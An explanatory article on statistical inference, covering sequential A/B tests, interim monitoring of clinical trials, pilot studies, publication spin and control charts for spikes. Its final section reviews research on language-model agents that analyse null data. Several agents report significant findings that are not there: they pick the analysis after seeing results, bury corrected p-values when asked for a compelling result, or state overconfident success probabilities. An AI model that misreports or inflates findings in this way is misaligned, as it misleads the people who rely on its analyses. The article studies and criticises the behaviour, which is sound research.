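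Deng, Lu and Chen (2016), in *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain*, prove that Bayesian testing remains valid under continuous monitoring when the team uses a proper stopping rule. *Covariance Estimation and its Application in Large-Scale Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) gives one such rule. If a team declares an effect only when the posterior odds exceed K, at most 1/(K + 1) of its discoveries will be false. With K at 19, that limit is 5%, because whenever the team stops under this rule, the probability that there is no effect is at most 1 in 20.

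That argument works if the prior is right. Suppose a team assumes that half of its ideas work when only one in ten does. When it calculates odds of 19 to 1 that an idea works, the true odds are about 2 to 1, and nearly a third of its discoveries could be false.

The assumed effect sizes matter just as much. Some dashboards show the probability that the new page is better. On day two, this probability is 93% if the calculation treats every possible effect as equally likely beforehand, and 62% if it uses the shop's record, with τ at 0.2 points. Under the first assumption, stopping when the probability goes above 97.5% or below 2.5% is the same as stopping at 1.96 standard errors, so a team that checked daily for 79 days would have the same 35% chance of declaring a winner between identical pages.

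A label can also make an ordinary p-value look like a Bayesian probability. Johari and colleagues show a dashboard whose "chance to beat baseline" was 1 minus the p-value, and this figure rose above 95% during a test of two identical pages. On day two of the checkout test, that dashboard would show 86%.

The two sides also promise different things. The Bayesian promise is about the average over all of a shop's ideas, while a 5% false positive rate applies to every idea that has no effect. A regulator who doesn't trust a drug company's prior has good reason to want the false positive rate controlled. ICH says that a badly specified prior can mean losing that control, and it expects companies to simulate what happens when the prior and the data conflict. Its members have not fully agreed on the section about Bayesian methods.

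For the checkout test, the dispute makes little practical difference. The Bayes factor equals Λ, so with τ at 0.2 points it is 1.03. If 30% of the shop's changes have a real effect, the day-two data raise the probability that this one does from 30% to 30.5%. A different τ wouldn't help much, since no value gives a Bayes factor above 1.23. A team that waits for a Bayes factor of 20 is following the always-valid rule, so it also gets the 5% guarantee.

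### Who sees the results of a medical trial

Medical trials also restrict who can see interim results. Under the ICH draft, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the results by treatment group while the trial is running. Its members have no conflicts of interest and no role in conducting the trial, and at least one must be a statistician with experience of interim monitoring. A separate group of statisticians prepares the reports for the committee. The committee sends the company a recommendation, such as continuing the trial, and the company should normally be able to follow it without seeing the results.

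Secrecy keeps early results from influencing how doctors and patients behave during the trial. If doctors hear that the new drug seems to be doing badly, they may take a noisy early estimate as proof that it doesn't work. They may then enrol fewer patients or different ones, and patients may stop taking the drug or drop out. ICH describes such effects as "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for". It recommends hiding the comparison even when the groups are labelled only A and B, and in trials where patients know which treatment they are getting.

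Decisions based on interim results can also reveal those results. If a trial uses a formula to increase its sample size according to the interim effect, anyone who knows the formula and the new sample size can work backwards to the effect. ICH suggests using only a few possible sample sizes, keeping the formula in a confidential document, or telling hospitals only that recruitment hasn't reached its target.

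These reasons apply less to a website experiment. Shoppers never see the dashboard, so an early lead can't change how they behave. The team does see it and might fix bugs only on the page that is ahead. But the main danger is that someone will act on the lead. A committee also guards against that by keeping the numbers from people who want a particular result.

The ICH guideline was still a draft in mid-2026. ICH members endorsed the text for consultation on 25 June 2025, and the US regulator's version, FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), is labelled "Not for implementation". Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) reports that the ICH assembly adopted one final text in June 2026, an annex to a different guideline. The next assembly was scheduled for 17–18 November 2026. *EU pharmaceutical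 groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the drug industry has broadly welcomed the draft but objects that companies would have to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than a conventional one. Interim looks with planned boundaries are much older than the draft and don't depend on its adoption.

### Benefit, futility and harm

Stopping a trial for benefit requires the strongest evidence. ICH expects results that are highly persuasive in both the size of the effect and the strength of the evidence. It also expects enough patients and follow-up to judge safety, which can rule out a very early look. Results keep coming in after the data cutoff for an interim analysis, so ICH asks companies to report both the analysis that stopped the trial and one that includes the later results.

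A trial can also stop for futility, when it has little chance of succeeding. Suppose the two checkout pages have sold equally well by the halfway point. The new page then has a 21% chance of a significant win at the end if its true lift is 10%, and a 0.3% chance if it gives no lift. The team might reasonably stop and test something else.

The same calculation shows that the day-two data changes the new page's chance of eventually winning only slightly. The 14-buyer lead raises that chance from 80% to 85% if the true lift is 10%, and from 2.5% to 4% if there is no lift.

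ICH recommends making futility rules non-binding, so that a committee can decide to continue after weighing safety and other results. Continuing doesn't raise the false positive rate, because the threshold for success was set as if the futility rule didn't exist. Some designs instead assume the team will follow the rule, and lower the threshold for success. A team that uses one has to stop when the rule is met, or its false positive rate is no longer guaranteed to stay within 5%.

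An experiment needs a separate stopping rule for harm. If the new checkout page is broken and none of its first 1,000 users can buy anything, while 40 users buy on the old page, the difference is about 6.5 standard errors. The O'Brien-Fleming type of boundary requires 12.3 on day two, so a shop that applied it in both directions would leave the broken page running. Monitoring committees have a duty to protect participants, and they commonly act on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because wrongly continuing a harmful treatment is worse than wrongly abandoning a useful one. The shop can similarly set a looser threshold for a fall in sales, accepting that it will sometimes withdraw a good page.

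### What an assistant needs to know

Suppose the product manager comes back on day 40. The old page has 800 buyers among 20,000 users, and the new page has 893 among 20,000. The difference is 2.31 standard errors, with an ordinary p-value of 0.02. An assistant can't tell whether this is significant until it knows four things about the plan.

- **The planned sample.** If the team always meant to stop at 20,000 users per group and look once, the result is significant. If it planned for 39,500, the test is only half finished.
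- **The planned looks.** If this is the third of five equally spaced looks under Pocock's design, the threshold is 2.41 and the result falls just short. Looks that nobody planned count too, if the team would have stopped on a good result.
- **The primary metric.** The 5% guarantee applies to the outcome that the team named before the test began. If that was revenue per user, and the manager noticed purchases only because they looked good, the p-value of 0.02 is one of many that might have caught someone's eye.
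- **The stopping rule.** At a first look halfway through, the O'Brien-Fleming spending function requires about 2.75 standard errors and Pocock's about 2.15. The same data would end the test under one rule and not under the other.

If nobody wrote a plan, the assistant can't reconstruct one from the results. It could still calculate a confidence sequence, which doesn't require a planned sample size or a count of how many times the data was checked. The value of τ has to come from outside this test, such as from the shop's past redesigns. With τ at 0.2 points, the interval on day 40 runs from −0.3 to +1.2 points, which still includes zero.

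These methods account only for chance. A two-day test that starts on a Monday includes no weekend shoppers, and no boundary corrects for that. The assistant should also ask whether the shop changed the split between the pages during the test, as some platforms do automatically to favour the leader. Suppose two identical pages share 7,000 visitors equally in a normal week, when 4% buy. The new page happens to lead, so it gets 90% of another 7,000 visitors in a sale week, when 8% buy. Over both weeks, the new page converts 6.6% of its visitors and the old page 4.7%, an apparent lift of about 41% even though the pages are identical. ICH warns about the same problem in trials that shift patients towards the treatment that seems to be winning.

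## What can a pilot study or a sudden spike show?

Stopping boundaries and confidence sequences are for experiments that are still collecting data. The twelve-person pilot trial has ended, and the app's jump in engagement one Tuesday wasn't part of an experiment. In both cases someone asks for a cause, but the data can support only a narrower conclusion. A pilot can show whether researchers are able to run a larger trial, and daily counts can show whether one day stands out from the rest.

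### What pilot trials are for

A pilot trial is a small rehearsal for a larger one. *The role and interpretation of pilot studies in clinical research* (Leon, Davis and Kraemer, 2011) lists what it can measure, including how many patients the team enrols each month, what share of eligible patients agree to be randomised, how many stay to the end and how closely they follow the treatment. For example, a hospital that wants 400 patients in two years needs to know whether it can enrol 17 a month.

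The main guideline on reporting pilots is an extension of CONSORT, the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials. The extension, *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016), advises against formally testing whether the treatment works, because a pilot usually has too few patients. Researchers who report an estimate of the effect should normally give a 95% confidence interval and no p-value. The extension does allow a test on a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for the one that matters (blood oxygen for survival, say), if the pilot has enough patients for it. The main checklist has changed since then, but the *CONSORT 2025 statement* recommends using the existing extensions for now.

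Even the results that a pilot is designed to produce are imprecise. If 22 of 24 patients complete follow-up, the rate is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 98%. Eldridge and colleagues therefore suggest caution about strict pass marks. They describe a team that was planning a trial of training for family doctors and had decided in advance that at least half of the practices it contacted should join. Only 24% did, and the team treated this as a reason to change its plans rather than abandon the trial.

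### Seven recoveries against four

The twelve-person pilot had no control group, so nobody can separate the effect of the treatment from the passage of time, the extra attention or the patients' expectations. Patients also tend to enrol when their symptoms are bad, so regression to the mean would make many of them look better even if the treatment did nothing.

Suppose the investigator had instead randomised 24 patients, 12 to each group, and 7 recovered with the treatment and 4 without it. The recovery rates are 58% and 33%, a difference of 25 percentage points. Newcombe's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval from −13 to +55 points. The results are therefore compatible both with a treatment that prevents about one patient in eight from recovering and with one that causes more than half of all patients to recover.

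Shuffling the patients shows the same uncertainty more directly. Suppose the treatment does nothing, so the same 11 people would have recovered in either group. If the investigator randomly split the 24 patients into two groups of 12, one of the groups would include at least 7 of those 11 people 41% of the time.

When the investigator asks why the treatment works, an assistant can give the two counts, the difference and the interval, and add that 24 patients are too few to show whether the treatment works or has failed. The pilot was meant to test recruitment and drop-out, and the assistant can say a good deal about those if the investigator supplies the figures.

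The same restraint applies to safety. If a side effect occurs in none of n patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is roughly 3/n (the rule of three). Leon and colleagues give the example of 15 patients on a drug, none of whom reports suicidal thoughts. The true rate could still be as high as 20%. For the 12 treated patients here, the limit is about 25%, so "no safety concerns" would be a poor summary of the pilot even if no side effects occurred.

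### Using a pilot to plan the main trial

The investigator may accept all this and still want to use the 25-point difference to choose a sample size. With recovery rates of 58% and 33%, a main trial would need about 60 patients per group for 80% power. But if the true effect is 10 points, a trial of that size would detect it only about one time in five, and 80% power would require about 370 patients per group.

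Leon and colleagues work through a similar case with 18 patients per group and a difference of half a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 1.17 standard deviations, and the sample sizes calculated from its two ends are 576 and 12 per group. Even that range of sample sizes is too narrow, because the interval includes zero and no trial is large enough to detect effects arbitrarily close to zero.

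Using the pilot's result to decide whether to run a main trial is just as risky. Suppose a third of untreated patients recover, and the investigator goes ahead only if the treated group of 12 has at least three more recoveries than a control group of the same size. A treatment that does nothing would pass this test about one time in seven. A treatment that raises the recovery rate from a third to a half, an improvement most doctors would be very pleased with, would fail it 58% of the time.

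Published advice differs. In *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board* (Pannuti, da Silva and colleagues, 2025), the statistical advisers of a dental implant journal write that a pilot or earlier study should guide the effect size used for planning. But they define it as the smallest expected difference that would be meaningful, and no pilot can show which differences are meaningful to patients. Leon and colleagues would leave that judgement to clinicians and perhaps patients. Eldridge and colleagues take a middle position and allow researchers to use a pilot's outcome data in the sample size calculation. One way to reconcile these positions is to take the spread of the outcome from the pilot, with a margin for error, and the target difference from clinical judgement.

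*Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?* (von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 early studies of programmes on smoking, drinking, violence and sexual health with the larger trials that followed. The researchers looked for features that make a pilot's results look better but are missing from the larger trial, such as having an expert deliver the programme. Even where they found none of these features, the effect was 51–67% smaller in the larger trial. Selection probably explains some of the drop, because pilots with disappointing results are less likely to lead to a larger trial and so be included in the comparison.

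### Spin in published pilots

Researchers often ignore the guidance. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* (Chung, Grant and colleagues, 2026) examined papers on hip and knee replacement for spin, wording that makes a study's result sound more favourable than it is. Two reviewers coded each paper in a random sample of 147, with 21 from each year from 2017 to 2023, and found spin in 130 (88.4%).

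| Type of spin | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Emphasis on the treatment's benefits instead of feasibility | 81.6% |
| Focus on statistical significance instead of feasibility | 60.5% |
| Non-feasible or non-significant results presented as feasible or effective | 27.2% |

The 88.4% includes papers that put benefits ahead of feasibility even when every sentence in them is true, so it is not a rate of false statements. The type closest to outright misstatement appeared in about a quarter of papers. Only 52 of the 147 studies were randomised trials, the kind Eldridge and colleagues wrote their checklist for. The rest included cohort studies and surveys.

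Spin, or slanted wording, appeared in 79% of abstracts and 80% of discussion sections but in only 57% of conclusions. An assistant that summarises one of these papers from its abstract will usually start from spin, so it should look for the numbers of patients and the intervals in the results instead.

Spin is similarly common in surgical pilot trials. McKechnie, Kazi and colleagues (2025), in *Spin Reporting Is Common in Pilot Randomized Controlled Trials in Surgery*, looked only at randomised trials and found spin in 59 of 72, or 81.9%. The share was 94.7% among trials published in 2011 and 67.6% among those from 2021. The CONSORT extension appeared between those years and may have reduced spin, though a comparison of two years is weak evidence of a trend. Chung and colleagues found no consistent change from 2017 to 2023.

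Rates in other kinds of trial vary widely, partly because reviewers define spin differently. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reports rates from 9.7% of abstracts in a set of lung cancer trials to all ten trials in a set on implanted defibrillators. A disappointing main result seems to encourage spin. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) reports spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. Spin appeared in 64% of trials that missed their main goal and 20% of those that met it, most often as optimistic language such as "encouraging" or "trend toward improvement".

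Pilot authors have a further motive, because a pilot that looks successful helps them win funding for the main trial. They also leave out much of what a pilot can show. *Feasibility indicators in obesity-related behavioral intervention preliminary studies* covers 600 pilots published between 1982 and 2020. Almost all reported statistics on whether the treatment worked, but most reported three or fewer feasibility outcomes, usually recruitment and retention. *The reporting of CONSORT items and key feasibility elements* covers 147 papers on hip and knee replacement, which contained on average 55% of the applicable checklist items.

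### The highest of 60 days

A spike usually has no control group, but it can be compared with earlier data. Suppose the app's users post 400 comments a day on average, with a standard deviation of 40, and nothing has changed for 60 days. One Tuesday they post 492, which is 23% above average and the highest count in that period. Someone asks an assistant what happened.

The count would be surprising if the person had picked that Tuesday in advance. It is 92 comments, or 2.3 standard deviations, above average, and with normally distributed noise a given day has only a 1.1% chance of being that high. But the person picked Tuesday because it was the highest of 60 days. The chance that all 60 days stay below 492 is 0.989⁶⁰, or about 52%, so nearly half of all uneventful two-month periods contain a day at least that high. On average, the highest of 60 such days is 2.3 standard deviations above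 the mean, so this Tuesday is a typical high.

Most people would also have asked about an equally large drop. The chance of at least one day with a spike or drop that large is about 73%.

### Control charts

The engineer Walter Shewhart devised the control chart in the 1920s to tell ordinary variation in a production process from changes worth investigating. The chart plots each measurement in time order, with a line at the average and limits usually three standard deviations above and below it. For the app, the limits are 280 and 520 comments, and the count on that Tuesday falls between them.

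The chart needs limits as wide as three standard deviations because the team checks it repeatedly, and each new point could cause a false alarm. With normally distributed noise, about one point in 370 falls outside these limits by chance, so a stable 60-day period has a 15% chance of at least one false alarm. With limits at two standard deviations, that chance would be 94%, and the team would be trying to explain noise every few weeks.

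Strict limits are slow to detect small lasting changes. If the app's true average rose to 440, a day above 520 would take about 44 days to turn up on average. Many charts therefore have a second rule, such as raising an alarm after eight days in a row on the same side of the average. That rule would detect the rise in about 19 days, but it would also cause some extra false alarms.

These calculations assume that each day's noise is independent, but it often isn't. A heated argument that begins on Monday may still draw comments on Tuesday, so several high days in a row may be weaker evidence of a lasting change than the calculations suggest.

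The day of the week also matters. Suppose weekdays average 420 comments and weekends 350, with a standard deviation of about 25 around each. The overall average is still 400 and the overall standard deviation still about 40, but the Tuesday is now 2.9 standard deviations above a normal weekday. Only about one uneventful 60-day period in ten would contain a day that far above its usual level, so the jump is worth investigating. A Saturday with 430 comments would be even more unusual for a weekend, although it is less than one standard deviation above the overall average. An assistant that has only Tuesday's count and the overall average can't tell these situations apart and should ask for the daily figures. Holidays, paydays and school terms cause similar patterns over longer periods, which 60 days of data may not reveal.

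### Faults in the data

Suppose the count had been 800, ten standard deviations above average. Chance would not plausibly explain that, but an error in the data might. Tony Twyman, a pioneer of audience research for British radio and television, is remembered for a rule that Storytelling with Data's *interesting data is probably wrong* quotes as "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong."

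Twyman's law works because errors can easily produce huge changes, while users rarely do. If a logging fault doubles the app's count once a year and users double their activity once in ten years, a doubling is ten times as likely to be a fault as a real change. These rates are invented, but a team can look up its own. In *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, Ron Kohavi, one of the three researchers behind the planning rule for the checkout test, recalls often invoking the law at Microsoft and Airbnb. He estimates that his colleagues found a problem that invalidated the extreme result about nine times in ten. His estimate is from memory and concerns A/B tests, so it isn't an error rate for daily spikes.

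A plausible story can delay the search for a fault. Inverted Passion's *Twyman's law* describes a homepage test at VWO, a company that sells A/B testing software. Windows users signed up for a free trial at a rate 400% higher than Mac users. Someone in marketing suggested that Mac users had better taste in design and disliked the page. That explanation fit the numbers, but the team eventually traced the difference to an automated testing service it had recently installed.

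Before explaining a large spike, an assistant with access to the data can check for duplicate events, a changed definition, a late batch of older records, and bot traffic. If it has only the number, it can ask the user to check.

### Novelty effects

Some spikes are real but temporary. When an app adds a new button, people press it to find out what it does, and activity rises until they lose interest. This is a novelty effect. The reverse happens when regular users are slow with an unfamiliar design at first and then get used to it.

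Testing more users does not remove a novelty effect, because the effect isn't random noise. Suppose the button raises comments by 20% in its first week and by 2% in every later week. A one-week test with millions of users would measure the 20% gain very precisely, but the team would be badly wrong to expect it to last. Even the average gain over twelve weeks, 3.5%, would overstate the long-term gain.

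For the checkout test, the assistant could suggest comparing new and returning customers, because only returning customers can notice that the page has changed. It could also suggest plotting the difference by days since each user first saw the new page. A gain that shrinks as users get used to the page suggests a novelty effect. Plotting by calendar date can hide this decline, because it mixes new arrivals with users who have had weeks to adjust. On day two, neither comparison would have enough buyers to show anything.

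### When a spike can be explained

Finding a known event near a spike proves little, though explanations usually start there. If the company sends an email, releases an update or runs a promotion on 20 out of 60 days, a day picked at random has a one in three chance of matching an event. The match means more if someone wrote down the event's expected effect beforehand, or if the count rose within minutes of the event.

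The strongest check on a single spike is usually whether it appears only among the people exposed to the event. Suppose the app sent a notification on that Tuesday to Android users, who normally write half of the comments. If the notification produced the 92 extra comments, Android users should have written about 292 and everyone else about 200. The Android count, which has a standard deviation of about 28, would then be more than three standard deviations above its average. If both groups wrote 246, the notification is a poor explanation, however well the timing fits. Something else may have affected Android users on the same day, though. To rule that out, the company can send its next notification to a randomly chosen half of them.

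An explanation suggested by one spike also needs to be tested on other data. If a notification caused the spike, earlier days with similar notifications should be high too. Independent records can also help, such as the server's request log when the jump appears in the analytics software.

The days after a spike also provide new data, so an assistant can wait until a set date before interpreting the spike, even though nobody planned a sample. If the average is still 400, the mean of the next three days has a standard deviation of about 23. If those days average 490, the level has almost certainly changed, and it makes sense to look for a cause. If they fall back to around 400, the jump did not last, and the team can leave it unexplained unless one of the other checks has found something.

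## Do language models find effects in data that contain none?

Language models often report effects in data that contain none, and how often they do so depends heavily on the request. Researchers can measure this with null datasets, which contain no real effect, so any effect a model reports is a false positive. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, reported success in none of 110 null datasets under one instruction. In another experiment, when asked for a compelling finding, it reported a significant result in 88% of null datasets.

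### Forecasting returns that nothing predicts

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Chang Liu (2026) gave four AI agents simulated monthly returns on an investment. Each dataset held 700 months of returns and eight unnamed series that might predict them. The agent could write and run code, with a limit of 40 calls. Its task was to build a model that forecast returns better than the average of all past returns. It then chose one of three answers: its model would beat that benchmark, its model would not, or it had found no predictability and was stopping. A separate program scored the model on 360 later months that the agent never saw.

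In 110 of the 350 datasets, nothing predicted the returns. In the other 240, exactly one of the eight series did, though weakly. The strongest predictors explained 1% of the variance in the next month's return. Over 700 months, the estimated effect of such a predictor would typically be about 2.7 standard errors from zero, so it is roughly as hard to detect as a 10% lift in the checkout test's full sample.

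For comparison, Liu ran conventional tests on each of the eight series and on the average return over the previous 12 months, using standard errors that allow for correlation between neighbouring months. Liu corrected for the nine tests with Holm's method, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni. It requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/9, the next smallest below 0.05/8, and so on.

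In 34% of the null datasets, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that its model would win. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 16%, GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%, and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B in 35%. The conventional test found a predictor in 8%.

The instructions set no significance level, so the agents broke no rule and each decided how much evidence to require. Their false positive rates show that they required little. An analyst who tested eight unrelated series at the 5% level, made no correction and reported any success would have a false positive rate of about 34%. For a single test, Sol's 16% corresponds to accepting any p-value below 0.16. By that standard, the checkout test's p-value of 0.14 on day two would count as evidence of an effect.

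The conventional test looks for evidence of a relationship, whereas the agents had to predict whether a model would beat the benchmark. They also stated the probability that it would, and in all 3,990 runs of the three commercial agents without a set significance level, they answered "yes" exactly when that probability was at least 50%. This rule would be sensible if the probabilities were accurate, but they were too high. Across all the datasets in the main experiment, including those with a real predictor, Opus's models beat the benchmark after 41% of its "yes" answers, against an average stated probability of 59%. The figures were 48% and 69% for Sol, and 35% and 66% for Terra.

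### Detection at equal false positive rates

Opus and Terra also found more of the real predictors than the conventional test did. That alone doesn't make them better analysts, because an assistant that declared a winner in every A/B test would find all the real effects.

A size-adjusted comparison sets two procedures to the same false positive rate, which statisticians call size, and compares how many real effects each one finds. With the full checkout sample, loosening the threshold until 34% of tests with no real effect passed would raise the chance of detecting a 10% lift from 80% to 97%. An assistant with a 34% false positive rate would therefore have to find 97% of these lifts to match an ordinary test with the same rate.

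Liu loosened the conventional test in the same way until its false positive rate matched each agent's. He set the threshold once using 8,000 fresh simulated datasets and once using the null datasets the agents had analysed. The last two columns show the agent's detection rate minus the loosened test's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Agent | False positives | Detection of the strongest predictors | Difference, fresh datasets | Difference, same datasets |
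|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | −10 (−21 to 2) | +6 (−6 to 14) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | −10 (−23 to 8) | −1 (−15 to 12) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | −3 (−13 to 7) | +11 (−2 to 24) |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | −42 (−53 to −29) | −26 (−45 to −10) |
| Conventional test | 8% | 56% | – | – |

None of the commercial agents had a clear advantage over the test, and Qwen3-32B was clearly worse. Its answers hardly depended on whether the data contained an effect. The two sets of differences are inconsistent because the agents' null datasets by chance contained unusually many misleading series. In 51% of the null datasets used for the matching, the best of the eight series looked significant before correction, compared with 39% in the fresh simulations.

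The design favours the conventional test. Each dataset had at most one true predictor with a straight-line relationship to returns, which is what the test is built to detect. The study therefore did not test how well an agent finds complicated relationships.

### Naming a significance level

Liu then added a sentence to the instructions, telling the agent to predict a win only if it would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, "taking into account every specification you evaluated". The sentence didn't specify which test to use or how to correct for trying multiple specifications.

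| Agent | False positives without the sentence | With it | Detection without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

(Sol's and Terra's figures without the sentence differ slightly from those in the previous table because Liu ran them again. OpenAI can change the model behind a name, and he wanted both conditions tested at the same time.)

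In the null datasets, 100 answers changed from a predicted win to something else, and none changed the other way. So the agents could apply a much stricter standard when asked. It is less certain that they can hold the rate at 5%, because with 110 null datasets, Opus's true rate under the instruction could be as high as 8%.

Any stricter threshold means missing more real effects, but Terra and Sol missed more than they had to. Opus found 45% of the strongest predictors, compared with roughly 39% for a conventional test with about the same false positive rate. Even a test with a 1% false positive rate would find about 25%, but Terra found 15% and Sol found 6%.

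Suppose a team asks about 100 return series, of which 10 have a predictor this strong. Without the sentence, Opus would report about 7 real predictors and 31 false ones. With it, Opus would report 4 or 5 real ones and about 3 false ones, which is a far more useful list. Sol would have slightly less than an even chance of finding even one of the 10 real predictors. A test that counted only false positives would rank Sol first, so a fair test of restraint must also count missed effects.

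Liu also tested a setup in which the agent submitted a forecast and a fixed statistical test, rather than the agent, judged it on the 360 withheld months. This kept false positives to 5% or less. However, it found only 25–28% of the strongest predictors, partly because the test used 360 months of data instead of 700.

### A sentence about earlier research

In a separate experiment, the three commercial agents analysed the same 160 datasets, only some of which contained a real predictor, under three versions of the instructions. One version added a sentence saying that earlier research pointed to a real signal, another added one saying that forecasting was very unlikely to work, and the third added nothing.

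| Agent | Sceptical sentence | No sentence | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The table shows how often each agent predicted a win. A Bayesian analyst would also consider earlier research, so some change in the predictions is reasonable. But the sentence gave no effect sizes or sample sizes to weigh against 700 months of data, and it tripled how often Sol predicted a win. The optimistic version also led to more predicted wins in datasets with no signal. A product manager who mentions that "this kind of redesign usually works" could therefore change the assistant's reading of the same four numbers, even without pressing for a favourable answer.

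The datasets in this experiment were flawed because they reused a limited pool of past market movements, and some of Terra's models exploited the repeats. When Liu counted all these cases in the way least favourable to his conclusion, the gap between Terra's optimistic and sceptical rates shrank from 53 to 42 points.

Answers also varied when the request stayed the same, which a user who asks only once would not see. Two runs of the same agent on the same data disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra.

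### When the request asks for a finding

Liu's agents could answer that they had found nothing. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) made that answer awkward by asking agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, with 2,000 participants in each trial. The agents could choose among nine outcomes, each measured after 6 and 12 months, and decide which participants to include and what to adjust for.

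Claude Opus 5.5 reported a p-value of 0.05 or less in 54% of the trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 88% and GPT-6 Luna in 98%. With 18 outcome measurements and many possible subgroups, almost any such trial will contain a significant result. The prompt also told the agents to explore the data freely, though it asked them to discuss how exploratory the finding was. These figures don't measure what the agents would do if asked whether the programme worked.

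The individual calculations were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's chosen analyses on new null data, only about 4–6% gave a significant result, which is roughly the rate expected by chance. The error came from Luna choosing the analysis after seeing the results. To measure this, the researchers reran Luna on random subsamples of the data. It chose its original analysis in 10% of the subsamples where that analysis looked at least as good as before, and in only 0.3% of the others.

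Using real data did not change the result. The researchers took three published studies and either shuffled who had received the treatment or invented a treatment that nobody had received. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 such datasets.

Opus, Sonnet and Sol corrected nearly all of their significant findings for multiple testing somewhere in their output, typically for more than 300 tests. But none of the agents ever returned the corrected p-value as its main result. It appeared in the opening of the written report for only 7–25% of the significant findings, depending on the agent.

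Sonnet behaved differently with another dataset. Asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" about a minimum wage increase in New Jersey, it declined to lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 analyses. Over repeated runs, it was no more likely to choose its original analysis when that analysis looked significant. It sometimes recognised the data as coming from a famous study, but disguising the data hardly changed the result. So a model's false positive rate on one task doesn't reliably predict its behaviour on another.

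### One hundred simulated people

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the mathematician Adam Kucharski simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six measures of behaviour, all random noise. He then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether the data contained any interesting patterns. It reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities each month, with a correlation of −0.23 and a p-value of 0.019. It also suggested that the small rise among postgraduates might reflect more flexible working hours.

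Kucharski asked whether the analysis was robust, given the number of comparisons. Claude then counted about 25 tests, multiplied the p-value of 0.019 by 25 to get 0.475, and concluded that nothing in the data remained significant after the correction. It added that it had picked the two most extreme education groups for a further test after seeing the pattern. If the tests were independent, 25 tests on pure noise would produce at least one p-value of 0.019 or less about 38% of the time.

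Claude's second answer was much better than its first, though Claude had all the information it needed the first time. The exchange doesn't reveal whether Claude reconsidered the evidence or gave in to a doubtful user. To find out, one would have to ask the same question about a dataset with a real effect and see whether Claude still reported the effect.

In a fresh session with the same data, Claude reported new findings. It said women had about twice as many leisure activities as men (12.4 a month against 5.8, p = 0.0001), and suggested that men and women either spend their free time differently or count leisure differently. It also reported that the relationship between screen time and walking reversed with age, and suggested that older people who use screens more may be more active generally.

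The correction that removed the first finding would not have removed this one, since 0.0001 × 25 is only 0.0025. Noise rarely produces a p-value that small when the test suits the data. Either the simulation was very unlucky or something was wrong with the calculation, and the model should have checked which. It is also suspicious that in the first session the model had called a finding with a p-value of 0.019 the strongest in the same data.

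Kucharski's demonstration consists of two sessions with one tool, so it gives no error rate.

### A fixed question about shuffled data

Agents do better when the question is specific and the instructions mention statistical evidence. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) took 11 datasets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether beautiful teachers get better ratings. They shuffled every column separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns, and ran GPT-5.2-Codex 100 times on each dataset. They told the agent to answer on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), and to give a "no" when the evidence for a relationship was not significant.

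The average answers ranged from 7 to 32, on the "no" side for all 11 datasets, even though some runs included a sentence expressing a strong belief that the answer was yes. Other runs included a sentence expressing the opposite belief. These results are good evidence that an agent can reject an effect when it has one question to answer and a stated standard to apply.

Some individual runs still went wrong. In one, the agent scored the claim that having children reduces extramarital affairs at 80, although its own tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87. It had calculated the p-values correctly but treated high values as support for the claim. In other cases, the agent tried several models and based its answer on the one with the smallest p-value. Rewolinski and colleagues attribute the vast majority of false "yes" answers to one of these two errors.

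Asking a second agent how reliable an answer was didn't help much. The researchers had it estimate how often a repeat of the analysis would give a more positive answer. On the shuffled data, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with what happened in the other runs.

### Judging a treatment from a list of patients

The tests so far let the agent run code, but *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) gave models only text. It used a task from psychology for studying how people form mistaken beliefs about causes. The model read a list of 20 to 100 patients, which showed whether each had taken a medicine and whether each had recovered. In all 1,000 lists, patients were equally likely to recover with or without the medicine. The model then rated the medicine's effectiveness on a scale from 0 (not effective) through 50 (quite effective)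 to 100 (totally effective).

| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 76 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 20.5% |

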